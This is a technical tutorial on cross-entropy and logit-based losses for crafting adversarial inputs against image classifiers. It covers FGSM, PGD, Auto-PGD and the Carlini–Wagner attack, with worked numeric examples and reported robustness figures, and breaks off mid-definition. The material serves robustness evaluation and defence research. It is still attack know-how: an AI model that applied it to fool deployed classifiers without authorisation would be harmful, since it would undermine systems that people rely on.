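# Cross-entropy and logit objectives for generating adversarial inputs

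## What is being optimised: inputs, logits, probabilities and the perturbation budget

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns images, where a classifier labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label to a copy that looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found their examples by deliberate search, which worked much better than adding random noise. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced the attacked models' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

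An attacker searches for adversarial inputs by choosing a loss, a number meant to rise as the classifier's answer gets worse, and adjusting the input to increase the loss. One common family of losses is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The other is computed from the logits, the raw class scores from which those probabilities come. The choice of loss affects how many adversarial inputs an attack finds, and therefore how robust the model appears.

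### Training and attacking

A neural network computes its answer from its input and its weights. Training holds the inputs fixed and changes the weights, so as to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes one input, so as to raise the loss on it. With θ for the weights, x for the input, y for its true label, δ for the change and L for the loss:

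- training: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y) across the training data
- attack: maximise over δ the value of L(θ, x + δ, y) for one x, with δ inside the permitted limit

Attacks use much of the same machinery as training. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how the loss changes with each weight, can also compute how it changes with each pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this to build a fast attack from the training cost function. Adversarial training, a defence, nests the attack's optimisation inside the training one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the inner problem is to find the input change that gives the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

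Attacking a network is in one respect harder than training it. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that a network usually has more weights than it needs to fit its data, which makes training easier, whereas an attack can change only the values of a single input. The loss, as a function of the input, also has many separate peaks, so a gradient method can stop at a low one and is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change.

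### From input to label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a chain. Every layer except the last turns the input x into a vector of logits z, one per class. The softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

People treat p_i as the probability that the input belongs to class i, and the predicted label is the class with the largest p_i. This is also the class with the largest logit, because the exponential function preserves order.

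A linear classifier with two input features and four classes is small enough to work through by hand. Each class has two weights, and its logit is the weighted sum of the features. The input is x = (3, 2) and the true class is 1.

| Class | Weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | (2, 0) | 2·3 + 0·2 = 6 | 0.875 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0·3 + 2·2 = 4 | 0.118 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1·3 − 1·2 = 1 | 0.006 |
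| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1·3 + 1·2 = −1 | 0.001 |

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Here it is 6 − 4 = 2, so the classifier is right. A negative margin means that the predicted label is wrong.

Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. The logits (16, 14, 11, 9) therefore give the same probabilities as (6, 4, 1, −1). Multiplying every logit by a constant generally does change the probabilities, because the ratio of two probabilities depends on the gap between their logits, p_1 / p_2 = exp(z_1 − z_2), and multiplication scales that gap.

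| Logits | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1, −1) | 0.875, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001 | 1 |
| plus 10: (16, 14, 11, 9) | 0.875, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001 | 1 |
| times 0.1: (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.342, 0.280, 0.208, 0.170 | 1 |
| times 10: (60, 40, 10, −10) | 0.999999998, 0.000000002, and two values near 0 | 1 |

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted label stays the same. Croce and Hein (2020) apply this to robustness tests in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noting that a classifier and its rescaled copy make the same decision on every input even though their cross-entropies differ. Any change that fools one therefore fools the other. High confidence is not evidence of robustness, since a developer could produce it by multiplying the last layer's weights by ten.

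### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on δ, the problem is trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attack may make, measured by a chosen norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, so ε = 4/255 allows every pixel to change at once by up to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For images, the attack must also keep every pixel within its valid range.

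In the example, classes 1 and 2 tie wherever the two features are equal. The perturbation δ = (−0.6, 0.6) moves the input to (2.4, 2.6), where the logits are (4.8, 5.2, −0.2, 0.2) and the label changes to 2. This δ has an L-infinity size of 0.6 and an L2 size of about 0.85. The nearest tie is at (2.5, 2.5), which is 0.5 away in L-infinity and about 0.71 away in L2. A budget of 0.6 is therefore enough to fool this classifier in L-infinity but not in L2.

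Half a unit is a large change to an input of (3, 2). Images need far smaller changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues explain with a linear model. If an input has n values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n. The same budget per value therefore has a larger effect on inputs with more values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the score moves by about 10.5, more than the spread of 7 between the highest and lowest logits in the example. Deep networks are not linear, but the effect carries over to them. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image network that takes inputs of this size, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

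Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues did this with the L2 norm. The result is a distance for each input, rather than the success or failure recorded under a fixed budget.

Neither norm accurately measures what people notice, and real attackers need not stay within a limit on either. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limiting attacks this way is highly restrictive and matches real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model that fails within such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands attacks within the budget may still fail under those conditions, so a good score at ε = 4/255 applies only to that budget.

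### Goals and access

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong class, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. In the example, an untargeted attack succeeds once its L-infinity budget exceeds 0.5, because class 2 is close by. A targeted attack needs a budget above 2.5 to produce class 3 and above 3 to produce class 4. Robustness figures for the two goals are therefore not comparable. Running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the best result also works as an untargeted attack, but it takes more computation.

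White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's weights and internal values and can compute gradients. Black-box access means that the attacker sees only outputs, which may be all the probabilities or just the top label, and the model's owner may limit the number of queries. Robustness tests normally assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. The assumption is also practical, because a model that withstands any attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, whereas surviving a black-box attack does not show that a model would survive a white-box one.

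### Why the attack needs a substitute loss

The attacker wants a wrong label, and the natural score for that is the classification error, which is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. Gradient methods cannot maximise this score. In the table, the first feature of the example's input falls and the second rises by the same amount. Cross-entropy here is −log p_1, where log is the natural logarithm and p_1 is the probability given to the true class.

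| Input | Classification error | Cross-entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 2.0) | 0 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| (2.8, 2.2) | 0 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| (2.6, 2.4) | 0 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| (2.4, 2.6) | 1 | 0.92 | −0.4 |

The error is a step function that stays flat until the label changes and then jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker at (3, 2) cannot use it to choose a direction. The other two columns change with every move. Attackers therefore optimise a substitute, called a surrogate loss, and hope that the label changes along the way.

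Maximising cross-entropy can fail to find an adversarial input even when one is available. Training minimises a surrogate loss that is an upper bound on the classification error, so driving the surrogate down also drives the error down. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) observe that this logic breaks when the attacker maximises the same surrogate, because an upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero. In a four-class version of their example, class 1 is true, one permitted change gives probabilities (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), and another gives (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0). The first has the higher cross-entropy, 1.35 against 0.71, but is still classified correctly. An attacker who ranks the two by cross-entropy therefore discards the second, which is the only adversarial input.

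An attack on a real network can raise the cross-entropy and still fail. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained image classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and returns it to the permitted region after each one. Cross-entropy generally rose more in successful attempts than in failed ones, but the two groups overlapped. In the ten failed attempts with the largest rises, the classifier had spread its confidence over several classes, and no single wrong class dominated.

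### Attacks as upper bounds on robustness

Robustness tests usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy would count an input only if no permitted change could make the classifier mislabel it. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every permitted change is in general intractable. An attack gives an upper bound. Running the classifier on an adversarial input confirms the failure, but an attack that finds no such input may have missed one. Suppose that an attack on the example had an L-infinity budget of 0.6 but only ever altered the first feature. It would get as far as (2.4, 2), where the logits for the top two classes are 4.8 and 4, and the classifier would appear robust even though the input (2.4, 2.6)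 lies within the same budget and fools it.

A proof can instead establish a lower bound on robustness. Carlini and Wagner considered this approach sound but much harder to carry out, and most published robustness figures come from attacks.

Defenders run these attacks on their own models partly because they expect real adversaries, and partly because random testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A strong search aimed at failure does far better. Undefended networks are too easy to fool to show whether an attack is strong; Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three gradient steps per image to fool a standard ImageNet classifier at ε = 4/255. On defended models, some images remain correctly classified after thousands of steps,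 and an attack's weakness can go unnoticed.

Xia and colleagues attribute the gap between true and measured robustness to three compromises: a norm ball stands in for all changes a person would overlook, a surrogate loss replaces the classification error, and an imperfect optimiser searches for the maximum. Each compromise makes the model look more robust than it is, and they think only the error from the surrogate loss might be removed completely.

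Weak attacks can make a defence look far more robust than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested published defences with stronger attacks. One ImageNet defence fell from 75% robust accuracy to 0%, and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell from 75% to under 10%. Adversarial training held up much better. It started at 47%, and the paper's table lists its true robust accuracy only as below that. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers whose developers had presented them as robust. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

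## Maximising cross-entropy against the true label

The most common attack on a classifier changes the input to raise the cross-entropy −log p_y, where y is the true label. As this loss rises, the probability of the true label falls, and if the allowed change is large enough, another class usually becomes more probable. The standard procedures all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and differ in how they turn it into a change.

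### The gradient

Substituting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives the form in which Croce and Hein write the loss:

−log p_y = −z_y + log(sum_j exp(z_j))

Take the derivative with respect to a single logit z_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the true class and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j), which is p_i. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class:

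- true class: p_y − 1
- every other class: p_i

In the four-class example at x = (3, 2), the probabilities (0.875, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001) give a logit gradient of (−0.125, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001). The entries always sum to zero, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

An attacker can change only the input, so the chain rule has to carry this gradient back. It multiplies each entry by the rate at which that logit changes with the input and adds the results:

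∇_x(−log p_y) = (p_y − 1)·∇_x z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i·∇_x z_i

In a linear classifier, ∇_x z_i is the weight vector of class i. For the first feature, the sum is −0.125·2 + 0.118·0 + 0.006·1 − 0.001·1 = −0.245. For the second feature, it is 0.232 with unrounded probabilities. Lowering the first feature and raising the second therefore increases the loss. In a deep network, backpropagation starts from the logit gradient and computes the whole input gradient in one backward pass through the layers, however many classes there are.

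The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the formula can also take this form:

∇_x(−log p_y) = sum over i ≠ y of p_i·(∇_x z_i − ∇_x z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises class i's logit fastest relative to the true class's logit, and its weight is the probability of class i. In the example, class 2 holds about 95% of the probability outside the true class, so the gradient points almost entirely towards class 2. The weights add up to only 0.125. A classifier that is more confident in the true class gives a smaller gradient, which can round to exactly zero.

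### Aiming at a chosen class

A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and lowers −log p_t. The derivation is the same, except that the 1 is now subtracted from the target's entry and the attacker moves against the gradient.

| Attack at (3, 2) | Logit gradient | Input gradient | Direction of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy to true class 1 | (−0.125, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001) | (−0.245, 0.232) | (−, +) |
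| Lower cross-entropy to class 2 | (0.875, −0.882, 0.006, 0.001) | (1.755, −1.768) | (−, +) |
| Lower cross-entropy to class 3 | (0.875, 0.118, −0.994, 0.001) | (0.755, 1.232) | (−, −) |
| Lower cross-entropy to class 4 | (0.875, 0.118, 0.006, −0.999) | (2.755, −0.768) | (−, +) |

The untargeted attack and the attack aimed at class 2 move the input in the same direction, but the targeted gradient is more than seven times larger. The absolute values of the entries in the gradient with respect to the logits sum to 2(1 − p_y) for the true-label loss and 2(1 − p_t) for the targeted loss. At the start of an attack, p_y is usually near 1 and p_t near 0. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.999, these sums are 0.002 for the true-label loss and at least 1.998 for any target.

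As the attacks succeed, the true-label gradient grows because the true class loses probability, while the targeted gradient shrinks because the target gains it. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) derives approximations for the targeted case. While the classifier gives some other class r at least 90% probability, the gradient is close to ∇_x z_r − ∇_x z_t, so each step lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's. Once the target itself has 90%, the paper treats the gradient as approaching zero. This is rough at 90%, since a tenth of the full weight remains, but it explains why the attack cannot raise the target's confidence much further. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to change the label, because the label has changed by then.

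### From a slow search to a single step

The earliest of these attacks was targeted. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen label l, and replaced that hard problem with an easier one:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The "box" in box-constrained L-BFGS refers to the limits on pixel values. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. With a high c, the best r is small and may not change the label. With a low c, the input changes more than necessary. The attacker solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the closest input that has the target label. Carlini and Wagner give cross-entropy as a common choice for the loss and write the distance as a squared L2 norm.

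In the example, with class 2 as the target and the squared L2 norm, c = 2 leads to about (2.67, 2.33), which the classifier still puts in class 1. With c = 0.5 the result is about (2.33, 2.68), in class 2. The label switches at c = 1, where the change has a length of 0.71, the true minimum. The search finds the exact minimum because the cross-entropy of a linear classifier is convex in the input, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also global. The cross-entropy of a deep network is generally not convex, so there the method gives only an approximation. Even so, the distortions it found on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, were alarmingly small. They averaged about 0.0065 over 64 images on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel.

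Each image needs a full optimisation for every value of c, which is too slow for producing adversarial inputs by the million during training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one gradient:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇_x(−log p_y))

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the input gradient, adding δ to x raises the loss by about the sum of g_k·δ_k over all input values k. Under an L-infinity constraint, each δ_k can independently take any value from −ε to ε, so the sum is largest when every δ_k is ε times the sign of g_k.

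In the example, the signs are (−, +), so with ε = 0.6 the method produces (2.4, 2.6), the adversarial input found by hand earlier. The method succeeds at any budget above the minimum of 0.5. The straight-line approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.29, but the loss rises by 0.79 because the gradient grows as the true class loses probability. The attack works despite this error because it uses the approximation only to choose a direction.

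For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact. There is only one wrong class, so the gradient points the same way everywhere and only its length varies. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a small maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

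### Many small steps

A single step fails when the right direction changes along the way. Suppose an attacker in the example has an L-infinity budget of 4 and wants class 4. One full step in the direction (−, +) leads to (−1, 6). The cross-entropy to class 4 falls from 7.1 to 5.0, but the predicted class there is 2. Four steps of size 1, with the gradient recomputed at each step, go through (2, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), where class 4 has a probability of 0.64. The direction changes from (−, +) to (−, −) after the first step because class 2 replaces class 1 as the main obstacle.

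Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this idea into what they call the basic iterative method:

x_0 = x
x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n + α·sign(∇_x(−log p_y) at x_n))

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves each pixel back to the nearest value that is both within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. The paper uses α = 1, so that each step changes a pixel by one unit, and runs min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule was chosen by judgement to give a pixel enough steps to reach the edge of its permitted range while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

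"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Increasing the budget then made little difference until about ε = 32, after which accuracy fell further, mostly because the noise destroyed the picture. The iterative method reduced accuracy more at budgets below 48, with finer changes that left the image intact.

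The same paper has a targeted version, which lowers the cross-entropy against the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack often produces errors the paper calls uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Targeting the least likely class produces larger errors, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. The targeted version also made the model misclassify most images at fairly small perturbation budgets.

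The version now in general use comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which identified the iterative method as PGD on the negative loss and started it from a random point. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, writes it as follows:

x_0 = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε
x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇_x(−log p_y) at x_t))

Π stands for projection, which moves the input to the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity budget, this is the same as Kurakin's clipping. A run has four settings: the budget, step size, number of steps, and whether to start from a random point.

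### Choosing the settings

The best direction for a step depends on the budget's norm. For L-infinity it is the sign of the gradient, and for L2 it is the gradient divided by its length, which keeps every step equally long while putting most of the change in the pixels with the largest effect. Projection then shortens the total change if it is longer than ε. Croce and Hein describe matching the step to the norm as standard practice.

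A sign step moves every pixel by exactly α, regardless of the gradient's size. PGD's developers chose it because it made the step size easier to set. Ozbulak and colleagues point out a drawback: the step discards all information about the relative importance of pixels, so one that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that dominates it. In their ImageNet experiments with equal total perturbation, the iterative sign method needed more iterations than the other attacks they compared.

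**Step size and number of steps.** Small steps follow a curved loss more closely, and large steps move further. After a random start, a pixel may need to move as far as 2ε to cross the permitted region, so the number of steps times the step size α should be at least 2ε. The settings in the PGD paper did not always meet this condition. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which cover at most 0.4 of a possible 0.6. On CIFAR-10, it trained with ε = 8 and 7 steps of 2, which cover at most 14 of a possible 16, and tested with 20 steps of the same size, which are enough to cover 40.

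Restarting the attack from a new random point may lead to a higher maximum of the loss. The evaluator runs the attack several times on each input and counts the input as misclassified if any run succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained MNIST network under increasingly thorough attacks.

| Attack (ε = 0.3) | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
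| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Evaluating with FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

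The same paper argues that PGD is close to the best that any attack using only gradients can do. Its evidence is a test on five images from each dataset, with 100,000 random starts per image. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, and no run had a much higher loss than the rest. Similar losses are still a poor reason to skip restarts. In the table, 20 runs fooled the model on 2.8 percentage points more of the images than one run did. This is consistent with the similar losses, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the label when an image lies close to the boundary between two classes.

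Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed what is now a settled recipe, testing small networks on pictures of clothing with 20 steps of ε/4, a random start and three runs per image. Durgule justified the 20 steps on the grounds that the loss had stopped rising before the end, but a loss can also level off because the step size is wrong.

### Auto-PGD

The run towards class 4 shows how a fixed step size can overshoot. At (−1, 0) the attack has succeeded, and the gradient for the second feature is only 0.03, so that feature is already close to its best value. The fifth sign step still changes it by a full unit, which moves the input to (−1, −1), where classes 3 and 4 tie. The sixth step returns the input to (−1, 0), and the run keeps alternating between the two points. A half-size step would have moved the input to (−1, −0.5), which is still in class 4.

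Croce and Hein list three faults in ordinary PGD: the step size is fixed, the method takes no account of how many steps it has left, and it does not react to whether the loss is still improving. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves the user only the number of steps to choose. It works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once.
2. At each step, compute an ordinary PGD move, then add three quarters of it to one quarter of the previous move. This carry-over, called momentum, steadies the large early steps.
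3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
5. After each halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and the gaps between checkpoints then shrink from 19% of the steps to 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely at first and searches more locally later. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128. A longer run also explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

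Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including those from the original PGD paper. They used 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value that Auto-PGD reached. This counts against the claim that no gradient method would do much better than PGD, and against treating a flat loss curve as a sign that the attack has found the maximum.

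The gain in robust accuracy is smaller. Across 43 models attacked with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32. It left the models with an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the variant that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had defences that made gradients misleading, and a step of 2ε worked best on those. The stronger argument for Auto-PGD is that it needs no tuning, since a defender who tests a model with one badly chosen step size may overstate its robustness.

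### Which label the attack uses

Maximising cross-entropy against the true label requires the attacker to know that label. If the photograph is unlabelled, the attacker can use the model's prediction on the clean image instead. When that prediction is correct, the two attacks are the same.

Attacking the true label and attacking the predicted label differ when the model is already wrong. Suppose the model assigns the input (3, 2) to class 1, but it belongs to class 2. An attack on the predicted label moves the input away from class 1 to (2.4, 2.6), which corrects the mistake. An attack on the true label moves it further into class 1. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting every clean error as a failure and attacking only the inputs the model gets right. An attack on the predicted label must also record that label before the first step. If the code recomputes the prediction at every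 step, it starts to push the input away from the wrong class as soon as the attack succeeds, possibly back to the right one.

Using the true label can cause a different problem in adversarial training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and found that it then classified FGSM images better than clean ones. This did not happen when they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class.

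| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, the attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it, so at least 12.1% of all the images must have gone from a wrong label to the right one. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They argue that a single step from the true label changes the image in a simple and predictable way, and that the network learns to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. Iterative attacks did not produce the effect, presumably because their changes are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with one-step attacks on the true label, and suggest using the predicted label instead.

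Replacing the true label with the predicted label changes nothing on images that the model already classifies correctly, because the two labels are the same. The replacement removes scores above clean accuracy, but it does not make a one-step attack strong. In the paper's results, a network trained on steps towards the least likely class kept 73.9% accuracy against the same one-step attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% against the iterative version.

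Later work disputes that using the true label causes label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step adversarial training. After such training, the gradients at the clean image and the attacked image can point in slightly opposite directions. A full step along the clean image's gradient may then lower the loss instead of raising it. On this account, training has made the loss curve near the training images, which weakens any attack that takes its direction only from the clean image.

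In both explanations, the fixed starting point is part of the problem, and *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a random start before the single step helped to prevent leaking. The PGD paper reported the same failure in networks trained with FGSM at large budgets, which overfitted to a narrow set of adversarial inputs and had no robustness against PGD. At small budgets, FGSM was a reasonable training attack because the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar inputs. Accuracy that rises under attack, or a large gap between one-step and iterative results, is a reason to distrust the one-step figure.

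### Why cross-entropy became the default

Attacks use cross-entropy partly for convenience, since most classifiers train on it and the code that computes it and its gradient already exists. Adversarial training adds a mathematical reason to use the same loss for the attack and the training. To update the weights, the trainer finds the permitted input with the highest loss and takes the gradient of the loss there. Danskin's theorem implies that this gradient gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss, provided that the attack maximised the same loss that the training minimises. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for real networks, but the method consistently lowered the worst-case loss in the PGD experiments.

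If the cross-entropy is below log 2, or about 0.69, the true class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier must be right. If it is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has less than 1/K of the probability, so the classifier must be wrong and the attack succeeds. Between these two values, the classifier may be right or wrong. This range widens with the number of classes. Its upper end is 1.39 for four classes, 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

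Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the logits. When one wrong class's logit overtakes another's, the two classes' weights in the gradient change gradually, whereas the gradient of the logit margin switches abruptly from one class to the other. The loss may still not be smooth as a function of the input, because the network that computes the logits may have kinks.

Finally, the gradient includes a contribution from every class, with each wrong class weighted by its probability, so an untargeted attacker does not have to choose a wrong class at the outset. These contributions can also cancel, which hinders the attack. In the example, classes 3 and 4 have opposite weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so if they were equally probable, their logits would together add nothing to the input gradient. The attack can also raise several wrong classes without putting any of them ahead of the true one, as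 in the failed attempts that Xia and colleagues examined.

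## Optimising the logits directly

The label changes only when a wrong class's logit overtakes the true class's, so an attacker can optimise the gap between those two logits instead of raising cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner made this approach well known with a targeted attack that searches for the smallest change to an image. Later attacks used their loss inside PGD, which needs far less computation.

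### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Suppose an attacker wants the smallest change that makes the classifier give an image x the label t, the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had tackled with L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with an objective f, chosen so that f(x') is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives x' the label t. They then solve:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

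D measures the size of the change, using the squared L2 norm in the main version of the attack. The constant c sets the weight of f, so a larger c makes success more likely but allows a larger change. In the L-BFGS attack, c multiplied the distance instead, so it had the opposite effect.

The objective they chose uses only the logits:

f(x') = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0)

The inner part of f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target. Once the target's logit matches the largest of the others, the outer maximum keeps f at zero, and only the distance term still has a gradient. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this loss the only difference from the L-BFGS formulation, which is true of the optimisation problem, but the optimiser and the treatment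 of pixel limits also changed.

In the four-class example, with class 2 as the target, f starts at 6 − 4 = 2. Moving the input from (3, 2) to (3 − d, 2 + d) gives a squared distance of 2d² and lowers f by 4d, until f reaches zero at d = 0.5. With c = 0.3, the best d is 0.3, which gives (2.7, 2.3), still in class 1. With any c of 0.5 or more, the best point is (2.5, 2.5), where classes 1 and 2 tie and the change has its minimum length of 0.71. Raising c further has no effect because f is flat beyond the tie. Cross-entropy keeps falling beyond the tie, and in the L-BFGS attack on the same input, giving the loss more weight moved the result past the boundary to (2.33, 2.68).

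A full run of the attack on an image goes as follows:

1. Choose a target label t and a starting value for c.
2. Write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any real number.
3. Minimise the sum over all the w values with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable.
4. If the result has the target label, record it and try a smaller c. If it does not, try a larger one. Return to step 3 until the search budget runs out.
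5. Take the closest successful image, round its pixels to the 256 permitted values, and check the label again.

The tanh substitution writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real w, so Adam can change w freely without producing an invalid pixel. A pixel with value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for one at 0.99. Pixels at exactly 0 or 1, such as the pure black backgrounds of handwritten digits, correspond to an infinite w, so the code has to move them slightly inwards before the search starts.

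**The search for c.** If c is too small, the attack fails. If it is too large, the early steps of gradient descent reduce f as fast as possible without regard to distance, which can lead to a poor solution in a deep network. Binary search narrows the range between a value that fails and one that succeeds. Implementations differ in how they find that range. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which adapts the attack to image captioning, starts at c = 1 and multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds.

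**The confidence parameter κ.** An image at a tie is barely adversarial. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, warns that a slight further change may restore the original label. The general form of the objective therefore replaces the zero with −κ (kappa):

f(x') = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

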